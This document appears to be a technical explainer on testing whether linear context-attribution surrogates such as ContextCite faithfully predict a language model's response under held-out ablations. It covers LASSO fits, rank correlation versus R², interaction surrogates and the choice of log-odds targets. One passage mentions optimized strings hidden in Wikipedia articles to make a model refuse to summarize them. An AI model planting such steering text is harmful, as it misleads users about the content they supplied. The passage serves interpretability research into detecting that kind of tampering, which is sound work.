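# Testing whether a context-attribution surrogate is faithful on held-out ablations

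## What is a context-attribution surrogate, and what would make it faithful?

A language model often answers a question using text supplied with it, such as a Wikipedia article or a page of search results. This text is the model's context. Context attribution means finding which parts of the context led the model to its answer. A reader can use it to check the answer against the sentences behind it, or to see whether someone planted a sentence that steered it. A context-attribution surrogate is a simple model, usually linear, that predicts how the probability of the answer changes when parts of the context are removed. Its coefficients serve as scores for those parts.

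Suppose a user gives a model a long article about Antarctica, asks about the weather there, gets a short reply, and wants to know which sentences the model used. The user could ask for citations, but it is hard to check whether they match what the model actually did. Deleting sentences is a more direct test, because if the model relied on a sentence, the same reply should become much less likely without it. But deleting each sentence on its own (leave-one-out) takes one run of the model per sentence and doesn't show what happens when several are deleted together. The surrogate method deletes many sentences at a time, at random, and uses regression to estimate what each one contributed.

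### Sources, masks and the response probability

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced the problem under the name "context attribution", along with a surrogate method that several later papers build on or test against. It calls each removable part of the context a source, which can be a document, paragraph, sentence or word. The paper mostly uses sentences, with an average of 32 sources per example in CNN DailyMail, a news-summarization dataset, and 166 in TyDi QA, where each question comes with a whole Wikipedia article.

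An ablation mask for a context with d sources is a vector v of d zeros and ones, with 1 for each source that stays and 0 for each source that is removed. ContextCite removes a source by deleting its text and joining what remains. Other methods replace the text with a placeholder, or leave it in place and reduce the model's attention to it, as *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) does.

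The response probability is then a function of the mask:

$$f(v) = p(R \mid \text{Ablate}(C, v), Q)$$

where C is the context, Q the question and R the response that the model gave with the full context. R stays fixed throughout. The model does not write a new answer under each mask; it only rescores the old one, token by token, and f(v) is the product of the token probabilities. Say the response has three tokens, and with the full context the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. Then f is 0.684. If deleting one sentence lowers the first of these to 0.3 and leaves the others alone, f falls to 0.228. The fall shows that the old answer has become less likely, but it gives no hint of what the model would write instead. To attribute one statement inside a longer response, one rescores only the tokens of that statement, with the earlier part of the response left in place.

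### How ContextCite fits the surrogate

The procedure has five steps.

1. Draw n masks at random, keeping each source with probability 1/2, independently of the others.
2. Delete the sources that each mask marks with a zero, and rescore the response to get f(v).
3. Convert each probability to log-odds, g(v) = log(f(v) / (1 − f(v))), which range over the whole real line and so suit a linear model better than numbers between 0 and 1.
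4. Fit a linear function of the mask, ĝ(v) = b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d, to the n results.
5. Read the weight w_j as the score of source j.

The fit in step 4 uses LASSO, a form of linear regression that charges for the size of the weights. In the scikit-learn software that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, LASSO picks the b and w that minimize

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(g(v_i) - b - w \cdot v_i\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|$$

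with the penalty λ set to 0.01. The first term is the squared prediction error. The second pushes small weights to exactly zero, so that most sources get no score at all.

That makes sense only if most answers depend on a few sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this by removing sources one at a time from contexts given to Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024. They counted a source as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a statement by at least a factor of two. The count was usually small, even in long contexts. LASSO also needed fewer ablations than ordinary least squares to reach a low prediction error on new masks. They argue from theory that the number of ablations required grows roughly as k log d, where d is the number of sources and k is the number that matter, so a long context requires few extra ablations as long as k stays small.

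Their Antarctica example shows the method at its best. The article had 98 sentences, which allow about 3 × 10²⁹ different masks, and the surrogate used 32 of them. The response depended mainly on two sentences. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues plotted the surrogate's predictions against the actual log-odds for random ablations, the points fell into four clusters: both sentences present, only the first, only the second, and neither. Removing both sentences lowered the log-odds by about the sum of the drops from removing each one alone, as a linear surrogate assumes.

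A weight can be converted into a change in odds. In another example, the model had to name an artist who worked with the band King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. It answered Steven Wilson, and the sentence introducing his album *Grace for Drowning* got a weight of 1.82. The surrogate therefore predicts that keeping that sentence multiplies the odds of the response by e^1.82, or about 6. The sentence with the release date got a weight of 1.79, and the one listing King Crimson among Wilson's collaborators got 1.46.

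Later papers have reused the method with few changes. *SelfCite* (2025) describes how to turn the scores into citations by selecting a subset of the sources, and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same fit to individual tokens.

### What "faithful" means

A linear surrogate predicts that removing source j lowers the log-odds of the response by w_j, no matter what else is missing. The language model may not behave this way. A surrogate is faithful to the extent that its predictions match what the language model does under the ablations in question, so faithfulness depends on how the masks are drawn and how the text is removed. For example, a surrogate could be accurate when half the sentences are removed but poor when only one is. Some measures of agreement test only whether the surrogate ranks the ablations correctly, usually with a rank correlation called the linear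 datamodeling score (LDS).

Whether a source supports a statement is a separate question from whether it influenced the model. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separated these two things, both of which researchers had been calling attribution. A corroborative attribution links a statement to a source that backs it up, for instance because the statement paraphrases the source or follows from it. The same sources would back the statement whichever model wrote it. A contributive attribution links the statement to a source that influenced the model, compared with what the model would have done without that source. Worledge and colleagues defined contributive attribution only for training data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues extended the term to the context, where removing a source means deleting it from the context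 rather than retraining the model.

A sentence can contribute to a model's statement without supporting it, as when the model misreads the sentence and states something false. A sentence can also support a statement but contribute little to it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a documentation page for pandas, a Python library, that correctly states that df.append() works in version 1.x. A model that learned this in training will answer the same way with or without the page, so the supporting sentence may score close to zero.

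Trinh and colleagues treat this as a failure of the attribution methods. They want a passage to get credit for the knowledge it contains, even if the model also has that knowledge in its weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had already listed the behavior as an unintuitive feature of their method and explained that it follows from the method's contributive aim. A score near zero is correct if the goal is to predict ablations, since deleting the sentence changes nothing. The disagreement seems to be mostly about which question a user wants answered, and someone who needs evidence for a claim should probably not rely on a contributive score to find it.

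Looking convincing is neither necessary nor sufficient for an attribution to be faithful. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) traces predictions to training examples. Researchers in that area often judged a method by looking at the examples it picked out, which the paper calls "often subjective and unreliable". Methods based on similarity between examples often gave results that looked compelling, but in the paper's experiments those methods could not predict how a model's output would change with a different training set.

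Cohen-Wang and colleagues report the opposite case, an attribution that looked wrong but was apparently right. They had hidden optimized strings in Wikipedia articles to make Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse to summarize the articles. For an article on Tupper Lake, New York, ContextCite gave its top score to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who immolated himself, not to the planted string. But the model refused to summarize that article even without the string.

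A surrogate that is faithful to a model also reproduces the model's errors. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied surrogates for neural networks trained to predict numbers from data. Several surrogates matched their network closely but still predicted the data worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

### Where the method comes from

Most of ContextCite's parts predate the problem of context attribution. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining one prediction of a classifier, in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME represents an input as a mask, a vector of zeros and ones marking which words or image patches are present. It removes some at random, reruns the classifier, and fits a sparse linear model to the results, giving more weight to samples close to the original input. In *bLIMEy*, Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Hepburn (2019) stressed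 that LIME belongs to a wider family of surrogate explainers whose components can be swapped. ContextCite changes the weighting so that every mask counts equally, which means the surrogate has to fit contexts with many sentences missing as well as nearly complete ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried the weighting from Kernel SHAP, a variant of LIME that estimates each feature's average contribution over all subsets, and found that equal weighting picked out more influential sources.

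Ribeiro and colleagues noted that if a classifier is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation of it. They suggested estimating the faithfulness of each explanation and showing the estimate to the user, but they proposed using the same samples that LIME had used to fit the explanation.

The check became stricter when the idea moved from input features to training data. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) fitted a sparse linear model that predicts a network's output on one fixed test image from a mask recording which training examples the network saw. Each mask requires a full training run. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, they trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the training set. They reserved some masks for choosing the sparsity penalty and others only for testing. On new random halves, the predictions had a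 correlation above 0.99 with the expected outputs.

Park and colleagues then used this kind of prediction to evaluate any attribution method that assigns scores, however it computes them, and introduced the LDS. ContextCite fits its surrogate in almost the same way as Ilyas and colleagues did. Cohen-Wang and colleagues name the difference that datamodels remove a fixed fraction of the examples, while ContextCite includes or removes each source independently. The change of setting also greatly reduces the compute needed, since each mask now takes one pass through a trained model.

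### Why the weights do not show whether the fit is good

A regression returns weights even for data that no linear function describes. For example, suppose a context has two sentences, A and B, and there are two imaginary language models. In the first, A and B give separate evidence and their effects add up. In the second, A and B state the same fact, so either one is enough. The table gives the log-odds of the response under all four masks.

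| Sentences kept | First model (effects add) | Second model (same fact twice) | Surrogate fitted to either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1.5 | −3 | −1.5 |
| A only | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| B only | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Both | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 |

Least squares on the four masks gives the same surrogate for both models, with a weight of 3 on each sentence. A LASSO penalty does not separate them either, since it shrinks both pairs of weights equally. The surrogate is exact for the first model but off by 1.5 on every mask for the second. It predicts that deleting A from the full context lowers the probability of the response from 0.99 to 0.82, but in the second model the probability stays at 0.95.

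Such repetition is common in real documents, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that linearity breaks down when many sources contain the same information. One of their randomly chosen examples may be such a case. Asked which party Sir Robert William Askin represented, Llama-3-8B correctly named the Liberal Party of Australia. The dataset included only questions that the article could answer, yet the highest score of any sentence was 0.039, enough to raise the odds of the response by about 4%. The scores are consistent with two explanations. The model may have known the answer from training, or the article may mention the party so often that a random half of it still gives the answer away. In the second case, deleting every mention would have an effect that the surrogate does not predict.

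Using a small number of ablations creates a second problem. *Tokengeist* (2026), a study of attribution in long conversations with AI agents, ran ContextCite with 64 ablations on conversations with a median of 77 sentences. At that median, a linear surrogate has more weights than measurements, so without a penalty it can generally match all 64 results exactly, whatever they are. LASSO selects a sparse solution from the many available, so the user sees a short list of sentences whether or not those sentences mattered. Liaw and colleagues make the broader criticism that surrogates and similar heuristics have no formal guarantee of accuracy for modern models. Their own algorithm has one, but it covers only leave-one-out effects and depends on an assumption about how smoothly the model responds.

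Faithfulness therefore has to be judged from the surrogate's predictions. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends checking faithfulness instead of assuming it, and for local surrogates it suggests a measure of fit such as R², the share of the variation in the target that the surrogate accounts for. In the constructed case, R² is 1 for the first model and 0.67 for the second, so it distinguishes two models that can't be told apart from the weights alone. With 77 weights and 64 measurements, however, a high R² on the fitted ablations would mean very little. Cohen-Wang and colleagues advise users to hold out a few ablations from the fit and use them to decide whether to trust the scores.

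## How is a surrogate scored on ablations it was not fitted to?

The test compares the surrogate's predictions with new runs of the language model. The tester draws new masks by the same rule as before, then repeats the ablation and rescoring steps to get the actual log-odds g(v) for each mask. The surrogate's prediction for the same mask is b + w·v, which requires only addition.

Fresh masks must not be used to fit the surrogate or to choose settings such as the LASSO penalty. Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid choosing a penalty on the fresh masks by using the same one for every response. Tuning the penalty instead requires a separate set of masks or cross-validation, which holds out one part of the fitting masks at a time. Fresh masks rarely repeat fitting masks by accident, since even 30 sentences allow about a billion masks. Five documents allow only 32, but then it is easy to run all of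 them and do without a surrogate.

### Four measures of agreement

Suppose there are m held-out masks with actual log-odds g₁, …, g_m, whose mean is ḡ, and predictions ĝ₁, …, ĝ_m. The root mean squared error (RMSE) and R² are

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(g_i-\hat g_i)^2}, \qquad R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (g_i-\hat g_i)^2}{\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)^2}$$

The RMSE is in the units of the target, so an RMSE of 0.5 means predictions typically miss by about 0.5 in log-odds, or a factor of 1.65 in the odds. R² compares the surrogate's predictions with always guessing the mean of the held-out results. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as that guess, and negative for worse ones.

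The other two measures are correlations. Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs (ĝ, g) follow a rising straight line, whatever its slope and height. Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to the numbers' ranks, so it depends only on their order. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the actual results and the summed scores of the sources that each mask keeps. The intercept b doesn't affect the LDS because adding the same constant to every sum leaves their order unchanged.

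The table gives an invented example with five held-out masks, whose actual log-odds are −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3.

| Surrogate | Predictions | RMSE | R² | Pearson | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable fit | −2.5, −1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Same, with weights and intercept doubled | −5, −3, 1, 3, 4 | 1.67 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Same, with intercept raised by 3 | 0.5, 1.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5 | 3.07 | −1.35 | 0.95 | 1 |
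| All weights zero | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

The LDS is perfect for the first three surrogates, which is fine for someone who only wants to know which sentences matter most. It is a problem for someone who reads the weights as effects, because if the weights are doubled, a sentence that multiplies the odds by 2.7 might appear to multiply them by 7.4. R² detects this error, and comparing it with the squared Pearson correlation helps to identify the cause. The squared correlation is the R² that the surrogate would reach on these masks after the best change of scale and intercept. In the second row it is 0.91 and R² is 0.30, so the order and spacing of the predictions are good but their scale is wrong.

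Rank correlation can also be too strict. Suppose one sentence shifts the log-odds by 8 and the others shift them by hundredths. The results then fall into two tight clusters, and a sparse surrogate with a single weight predicts them with an R² above 0.99. But the LDS counts the order inside each cluster as much as the order between them. With many masks and the usual averaging of tied ranks, this surrogate gets an LDS of about 0.87. If it also has a few tiny spurious weights that break the ties at random, the LDS falls to about 0.75, although the predictions hardly change.

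### Why the rank correlation became standard

Park and colleagues designed the LDS as a single test for very different training-data attribution methods. Comparing scores with leave-one-out effects or Shapley values (a feature's average contribution over all subsets) took too much computation for large models, and results on side tasks, such as finding mislabeled examples, depended too much on the details of the task. They observed that most methods treat a group's importance as the sum of its members' scores, so almost any method can make a prediction for a subset by adding up its scores. Rank correlation suits this test because many scores, such as attention weights or text similarities, have no natural unit for measuring error.

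They also pointed out that, with unlimited compute, an "optimal" method for the LDS is to fit the scores directly to the results of random subsets. ContextCite does this for contexts, so it has an advantage on this measure over attention or similarity scores, which are not fitted to ablations.

Park and colleagues drew subsets of a fixed size, so a method that gives every example the same score makes the same prediction for every subset, and its LDS is undefined. If masks keep each sentence independently, as ContextCite's fitting masks do, the number of kept sentences varies. Equal scores then predict that the response is more likely when more sentences are kept, which is often true. If 20 of 98 sentences matter equally and the rest don't matter, these predictions have a Pearson correlation of about 0.45 with the log-odds. With 2 relevant sentences, the correlation is 0.14. A modest positive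 LDS is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right sentences.

### When the response hardly depends on the context

Suppose a model learned an answer in training and gives it log-odds of about 4, a probability of 0.98, whichever context sentences remain. Across random masks, the log-odds have a standard deviation of only 0.05. LASSO will probably set every weight to zero, leaving a surrogate that predicts about 4 for every mask.

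The RMSE of this surrogate is 0.05, far better than anything in the table above. Its R² is about 0, and its correlation with the results is undefined because its predictions never vary. The surrogate's implication that no sentence matters is correct to within about 0.001 of probability, so it would be a mistake to reject it for its low R², which reflects an unused context. A high score can also mislead. A surrogate fitted without a penalty might track these tiny shifts in probability well enough to reach an LDS of 0.9, and the user would see a high score and a ranked list of sentences for an answer that needed none of them.

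The spread of the held-out log-odds is therefore worth checking before any of the four measures. When the spread is tiny, one more run with the whole context removed helps explain why. If the response stays likely, the model doesn't need the context. If it becomes unlikely, the context probably repeats the answer so often that a random half still contains it. For the question about Sir Robert Askin's party, such a run could have distinguished between the two possible explanations of the low scores.

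Other responses vary enormously. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B summarized a news article about an online gambling firm, and the highest-weighted sentence of the article had a weight of 34.3 for one sentence of the summary, compared with a top weight of 1.82 in the King Crimson example. Long statements tend to have larger weights because the probabilities of many tokens multiply. An RMSE of 2 would be good for the summary but useless for the King Crimson example, and a plain average of RMSE over many responses mostly reflects the ones that vary most.

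### What held-out error consists of

A linear surrogate can predict inaccurately for two reasons. The language model may behave in a way that no linear function describes, or there may have been too few fitting ablations to find the best linear function. The remedies differ, so it helps to know how much of the error comes from each cause.

The first part has an exact expression, due to Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*. They studied training data, but the mathematics applies to any function of a random mask. Write x_j = 1 if source j stays and x_j = −1 if it goes. Then any function of the mask is a sum of a constant, a term for each source, a term for each pair, and so on:

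$$g = c_\emptyset + \sum_j c_j x_j + \sum_{j<k} c_{jk}\, x_j x_k + \dots$$

At a keep rate of 1/2 the products of x's are uncorrelated with each other and each has variance 1. The variance of g is therefore the sum of the squared coefficients, leaving out the constant. The coefficient c_j is half the effect of keeping source j, averaged over all combinations of the other sources. Saunshi and colleagues proved that the best linear surrogate has weights 2c_j, and that its mean squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients for pairs and larger groups. The best R² that any linear surrogate can reach is then the share of the variance in first-order effects:

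$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{\sum_j c_j^2}{\sum_{S \neq \emptyset} c_S^2}$$

We can check this with the earlier model, where sentences A and B contained the same fact. Its log-odds were −3 with both sentences removed and 3 otherwise, or 1.5 + 1.5x_A + 1.5x_B − 1.5x_A x_B. The two first-order terms together contribute 4.5 to the variance and the pair term contributes 2.25, so the ceiling is 4.5/6.75, or 0.67, as before.

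If m sentences state the fact and any one of them is enough, the ceiling is m/(2^m − 1), which is 0.43 for three copies, 0.27 for four and 0.16 for five. The same formula holds when the response needs all m sentences at once, as it might for a question that combines several facts. These are extreme cases with an all-or-nothing response, and real log-odds usually change more gradually. But they show that a few repeated sentences can prevent a good R² however many ablations one runs.

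The second part follows from the same lack of correlation between the terms. At a keep rate of 1/2, the expected squared error on new masks is

$$\underbrace{\sum_{|S|\ge 2} c_S^2}_{\text{not linear}} \;+\; \underbrace{\delta^2 + \tfrac14\sum_j (w_j - 2c_j)^2}_{\text{badly estimated}}$$

where δ is the error in the surrogate's average prediction. If 100 weights are each off by 0.2, this adds 1 to the squared error. One weight that is off by 2 adds the same amount. A user would hardly notice the first mistake in a list of top sentences, but the second could put the wrong sentence first.

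Most of the estimation error comes from having few ablations, and the LASSO penalty itself adds little. According to a formula from Saunshi and colleagues, with many ablations, a penalty of 0.01 in ContextCite's version of LASSO shrinks each weight by about 0.04, or to zero if the average effect is smaller than that.

The simplest way to separate the two parts is to refit the surrogate with increasing numbers of ablations and score each fit on the same held-out masks. Estimation error shrinks with more ablations but the non-linear part remains, so the level at which the held-out score flattens out is a rough measure of the non-linear part.

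Saunshi and colleagues also estimate the non-linear part without fitting a surrogate. They draw a mask, then make a second mask by copying each entry with probability ρ and redrawing it otherwise. The product of the two results, averaged over many pairs, equals B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + …, where B_k is the sum of the squared coefficients for groups of k sources. They measure this average at a few values of ρ and fit a polynomial to get B₀ and B₁. The rest of the total is the non-linear part. For the repeated fact, the polynomial is 2.25 + 4.5ρ + 2.25ρ². The method needs only results under chosen masks, so it should work for contexts too. By their bound, the number of runs doesn't depend on the number of sources, but halving the error takes about eight times as many runs.

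They applied it to 1,000 test examples, using networks trained on random subsets of the data. For almost half of the examples, the non-linear part was below 10% of the total, and the linear fit looked best where the networks were confident, whether right or wrong. But their total includes the squared mean B₀, so this share is not 1 − R². In the case above with log-odds of 4 and a spread of 0.05, the non-linear share would be below 0.02% even if a linear surrogate explained none of the variation. This choice of denominator may partly explain why the fit looked best on confident predictions.

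Training-data attribution has a third source of error that context attribution avoids. Two training runs on the same subset give different networks, and Saunshi and colleagues suggest using 10 to 50 runs per subset to average out the randomness. A context ablation only rescores a fixed response with a fixed model, so f(v) is the same each time apart from small numerical differences. If R² levels off at 0.7 with ample fitting ablations, and there are enough held-out masks to measure it well, the unexplained 30% of the variance is repeatable behavior of the language model that a more flexible surrogate could in principle predict.

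### How ContextCite scored

For the RMSE test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 1,000 examples each from CNN DailyMail and from Natural Questions, a set of Google queries paired with Wikipedia articles. They generated responses with Llama-3-8B, split each response into sentences, fitted a surrogate for each sentence with different numbers of ablations, and averaged the RMSE on held-out masks. In this test, LASSO needed fewer ablations than ordinary least squares, as one would expect if the penalty mainly reduces estimation error. The paper plots the errors but gives no R², so it is hard to judge how much of the variation the surrogates explained.

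The LDS comparison used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: CNN DailyMail, TyDi QA and Hotpot QA, whose questions each need facts from more than one document. The models were Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and the surrogates were fitted to 32, 64, 128 or 256 ablations. The comparison set ContextCite against leave-one-out effects, average attention weights, the size of the gradient for each source, and the similarity in meaning between source and statement. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat all of them, and more ablations improved its score further. Attention scored nearly as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. Further tests on Mistral-7B, and a smaller one on Llama-3-70B with 32 ablations, gave the same ranking. All of these models date from 2023 or 2024.

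The paper calls the masks for the RMSE test held out, but it doesn't make clear whether the LDS masks were too. It says only that they were "randomly sampled" and doesn't give their number. Scoring on the fitting masks would inflate ContextCite's LDS but not the other methods'. The results suggest that this did not happen, because the reported LDS rises with the number of ablations, while a surrogate scored on its own fitting masks should look best when there are few of them.

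Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried single words as sources on DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph. ContextCite again matched or beat the other methods, but its LDS was lower than with sentences as sources. The researchers suggest that a statement may depend on many words, making the true weights less sparse, or that words may depend on each other more strongly than sentences do, making a linear surrogate fit less well. These are the two parts of held-out error, and a single LDS value can't separate them.

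### Surrogates that include interactions

Two papers from Berkeley provide the missing comparison, reporting R² on held-out masks for linear surrogates and for surrogates that include terms for combinations of sources. Such terms are difficult to use because there are so many of them. A context with 100 sources has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few combinations have large coefficients in the expansion above. It chooses the fitting masks using an error-correcting code, the kind that lets a receiver repair a garbled message, so that those combinations can be identified from the pattern of results.

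The tests of SPEX used DistilBERT on movie reviews and a small Llama model from 2024 on DROP and HotpotQA. The sources were sentences for HotpotQA and words for the other two datasets. Each response had 10,000 random test masks. On long inputs, SPEX reconstructed the outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that give each source a single score. It needs many runs of the model, about 20,000 for an input with 100 sources.

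Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this number about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a combination of sources has a large coefficient, the smaller combinations inside it usually do too. This held more than 80% of the time in samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. Gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, learn functions of this form well. ProxySPEX fits such trees to random ablations and extracts the important combinations from them. On the two tasks where the researchers checked, about 200 terms were enough to preserve the accuracy of the full set of trees.

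Their comparison of ProxySPEX with LASSO is the most useful one here because they varied the number of fitting masks. For inputs with n sources, they used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n masks, or 768 to 7,168 masks for a HotpotQA context of 64 to 128 sentences. They chose the LASSO penalty by cross-validation and scored every surrogate on 1,000 test masks per example. ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25% more faithful than the linear methods on average. As masks were added, LASSO's R² leveled off while ProxySPEX's kept rising.

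A plateau at several thousand masks suggests that the remaining error is the non-linear part, since many more ablations would have helped if the weights were badly estimated. DROP, with words as sources, was one of the datasets, so it seems likely that dependence between words explains at least some of ContextCite's lower LDS there, although a shortage of data probably also contributed at 32 to 256 ablations.

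A more flexible surrogate can do worse than a simpler one. SPEX did worse than LASSO with the smaller numbers of masks, because it had too few results to find the right combinations. Allowing interactions lowers the non-linear part of the error but can raise the estimation part by more. With ContextCite's 32 ablations, a sparse linear surrogate may well be the best choice even where the language model is clearly not linear.

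The two lines of work aren't directly comparable. Kang, Butler and their colleagues replaced removed text with a placeholder, whereas ContextCite deletes it. They also predicted the log-perplexity of the response (an average over its tokens) instead of its log-odds, used 50 to 100 examples from each question-answering dataset, and chose tasks that require combining information. Still, ContextCite's high LDS and the shortfall in R² can both be correct, even for the same responses. Suppose three sentences each support an answer, and the log-odds are −4, 2, 3 and 3.5 when none, one, two or all three remain. The best linear surrogate gives each sentence a weight of 2.125. It ranks every ablation correctly, so its LDS is 1, but its R² is only 0.66, and it predicts log-odds of 5 for the full context instead of 3.5.

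## What changes when the target is log-odds instead of probability?

In the example with three supporting sentences, the predicted log-odds of 5 and the actual 3.5 correspond to probabilities of 0.993 and 0.971, a difference that few users would care about. So the size of an error depends on the target. The fitted weights do too, because least squares prioritizes fitting the differences that are large on the target's scale.

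### Why a straight line suits probabilities badly

A linear surrogate gives each sentence the same effect whatever else is in the context. This is often impossible for probabilities. If a sentence raises the probability of the response from 0.2 to 0.8 on its own, it can't add 0.6 in a context where the probability is already 0.8.

In the first imaginary model from the start, sentences A and B each add 3 to the log-odds. The probability of its response is 0.18 with neither sentence, 0.82 with either one alone and 0.99 with both. The table gives the best linear surrogate for each target.

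| Target | Weight of each sentence | Best R² | Predicted probability with both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.86 | 1.10 |
| Log-probability | 0.85 | 0.77 | 1.37 |
| Log-odds | 3 | 1 | 0.99 |

Taking the logarithm of the probability removes the lower bound at 0 but leaves an upper bound, since log 1 = 0, and here it makes the fit worse. Log-odds have no bounds, which is why Cohen-Wang and colleagues use them.

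A sum on the log-odds scale is a product on the odds scale. The odds of the response are p/(1 − p), so if the log-odds are b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d, then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{b}\prod_{j=1}^{d} e^{w_j v_j}$$

and keeping source j multiplies the odds by e^{w_j}. What that does to the probability depends on the starting point. A factor of 6 raises a probability of 0.01 to 0.057, 0.5 to 0.86, and 0.9 to 0.98. Bayes' rule has the same form, with independent pieces of evidence multiplying the odds of a hypothesis. A language model that weighed sentences this way would be exactly linear in log-odds, though nothing guarantees that real models do.

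Another argument for log-odds comes from how a language model computes probabilities. It gives every possible token a raw score (a logit), then turns the scores into probabilities in its last step. For a response of one token, taking log-odds mostly undoes that step, leaving the token's score minus a smoothed maximum of the other tokens' scores. In training-data attribution, Park and colleagues let the user choose the target, but called the raw logit the natural choice for logistic regression, a classifier whose logit is a weighted sum of its inputs. Longer responses don't have a single logit, so the argument is weaker for them.

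The two-sentence example favors log-odds by construction. Log-odds doesn't help when sentences repeat the same fact, as A and B do in the second imaginary model. The response there has only two possible probabilities. Changing the target changes their values but not which ablations produce them, so the best R² stays at 0.67 on all three scales.

### From log-probability to log-odds

Software usually returns the log-probability of each token, and their sum is L = log p. The log-odds follow from

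$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log p - \log(1-p) = L - \log\left(1-e^{L}\right)$$

Computing the log-odds directly from L is safer than computing p first. In 32-bit arithmetic, p rounds to zero once L is below about −104, which a response of a few hundred tokens can easily reach, and the log-odds then become minus infinity. Similarly, 1 − p rounds to zero when p is within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1. Most numerical libraries have an expm1 function that computes e^L − 1 accurately in that range.

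The two log scales differ by −log(1 − p), which is large only when the response is likely.

| Fall in probability | Fall in log-probability | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.90 | 0.095 | 2.40 |
| 0.90 to 0.50 | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| 0.50 to 0.10 | 1.61 | 2.20 |
| 0.01 to 0.000001 | 9.21 | 9.22 |

A small change in log-probability corresponds to a change in log-odds 1/(1 − p) times as large. This factor is 100 at p = 0.99, 2 at p = 0.5 and 1.01 at p = 0.01.

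Long responses usually have a low total probability, even when each token is likely. Forty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a total probability of 0.015, at which log-probability and log-odds differ by only 0.015. The choice between these two scales therefore matters mainly for short answers, such as a name or a date, and for longer text that the model predicts with near certainty, such as a copied sentence, since forty tokens at 0.999 each still have a total probability of 0.96.

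For those confident responses, log-odds can exaggerate small changes in probability. A rise from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds about 4.6 to the log-odds, the same as a rise from 0.5 to 0.99. The surrogate has to fit both changes equally well, even though the first matters little to someone who wants to know what the model would probably have answered without a sentence.

### Same ranks, different weights

An increasing transformation of the results doesn't change their ranks. For a fixed set of scores, the LDS is therefore the same whether the results are probabilities, log-probabilities or log-odds, unless rounding has turned very small probabilities into ties at zero. So Cohen-Wang and colleagues can fit their surrogate to log-odds and define the LDS on probabilities without inconsistency. RMSE, R² and Pearson correlation do change with the target.

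Refitting the surrogate to log-odds also changes the scores, which can change the LDS. Suppose a response contains an unusual name that appears in four sentences of the context. If all four are missing, the model has almost no chance of producing the name, and the log-odds of the response are −30. If at least one remains, the probability of the response is 0.9 when a fifth sentence is present and 0.5 when it isn't. The next table shows the best linear surrogates over all 32 masks, fitted without a penalty.

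| Target of the fit | Weight of the fifth sentence | Weight of each name sentence | R² on that target | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.375 | 0.0875 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Log-probability | 0.55 | 3.70 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Log-odds | 2.06 | 3.89 | 0.28 | 0.41 |

The fit to probability ranks the fifth sentence first, while the other two fits rank it last. This difference comes from the one-sixteenth of masks that remove all four name sentences. Those masks account for 92% of the variance in log-odds, so least squares shifts the whole surrogate toward them, but its predictions for them are still off by about 21.

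There is a case for both rankings. The fifth sentence raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 under nearly every mask, while the name sentences matter only when all of them are removed, which makes the response practically impossible. But the ranking's dependence on the exact figure of −30 seems hard to defend. At −15 the response would still be practically impossible, and no user would notice the change, but the weight of each name sentence would fall from 3.89 to 2.01, slightly below that of the fifth. Putting a floor under the target, at −10 for instance, would limit this effect but add another arbitrary setting.

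Small samples make this worse. A set of 32 random masks contains two of the extreme ones on average, but about 13% of such sets contain none. A surrogate fitted to one of those sets would miss the name sentences, and if the held-out set also lacked extreme masks, the surrogate would still get an excellent R². Plotting predicted against actual values, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do for randomly chosen examples, shows whether the score depends heavily on a few outliers.

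### Reading one scale against another

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a third scale for the top-k drop, which is the decrease in the response's log-probability when the k highest-scored sources are removed. A weight and a drop for the same sentence are therefore in different units. Converting a predicted log-odds value ĝ into a predicted log-probability, −log(1 + e^{−ĝ}), makes them comparable.

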